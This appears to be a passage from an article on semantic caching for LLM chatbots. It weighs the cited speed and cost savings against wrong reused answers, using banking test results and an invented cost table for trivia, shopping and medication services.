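A case study in InfoQ, a software publication, describes tests on 1,000 real banking queries. A customer who wrote "I don't want this card anymore" got instructions for closing an investment account, with a match score of 88.7%. Someone looking for cash machines got instructions for checking a loan balance, at 80.9%. With a match threshold of 0.7, the false positive rate reached 99% for some embedding models. The team concluded that the design of the cache mattered more than the choice of model. It is unclear whether any customer acted on a wrong answer.

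Schroeder and colleagues quote a researcher at an international car-sharing company who wanted to use a semantic cache but could not. Most of the other evidence comes from benchmarks, and documented harm to users is scarce. This scarcity is weak evidence of safety, because a user who receives an answer stored for someone else's question will probably take it for an ordinary chatbot mistake, and only the operator's logs would show the cause.

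### When a 2% error rate is acceptable

The saving is also easy to overstate. In their slides, Schroeder and colleagues advertise replies 100 times faster and costs 10 times lower, but the average wait and cost can't fall that far unless nearly every question gets a stored answer. In a test by Cui and colleagues with 2,000 chat prompts, vCache answered 327 from the cache and cut the average wait by 24% at the highest load, while Surplus answered 483 and cut it by 32%.

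Suppose a service receives a million questions a month and answers 30% of them from its cache, saving 1 cent each time, or $3,000 a month. If 2% of the reused answers are wrong where the model would have been right, users get 6,000 wrong answers a month because of the cache. These figures are invented.

| Service | Cost of each wrong answer | Total cost of errors | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film trivia, where the user asks again | $0.05 | $300 | Gains $2,700 |
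| Online shop, where the customer phones support | $5 | $30,000 | Loses $27,000 |
| Medication advice, where 1 error in 1,000 causes $100,000 of harm | $100 | $600,000 | Loses $597,000 |

At a 2% error rate, the cache is worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs less than 50 times what a reused one saves. Here, that limit is 50 cents. The shop would break even at an error rate of 0.2%, and the medication service at 0.01%.

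The operator keeps the savings, while users bear much of the harm from errors, so an operator that considers only its own expenses will set the similarity threshold too low. *Rethinking Caching for LLM Serving Systems* (2025) presents SISO, a cache that can lower its threshold when the servers are busy. This may be reasonable for film trivia, since slow replies also hurt users. But a wrong answer about medication is just as harmful when the servers are busy.

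The errors may also affect the same people every time. If the shop's cache confuses "cancel my order" with "change my order", nearly everyone who tries to cancel may get the wrong instructions. Cui and colleagues mention a cache that sets a different threshold for each category of question. A bank with a similar cache could freely reuse answers about branch opening hours and send every request to close an account to the model.
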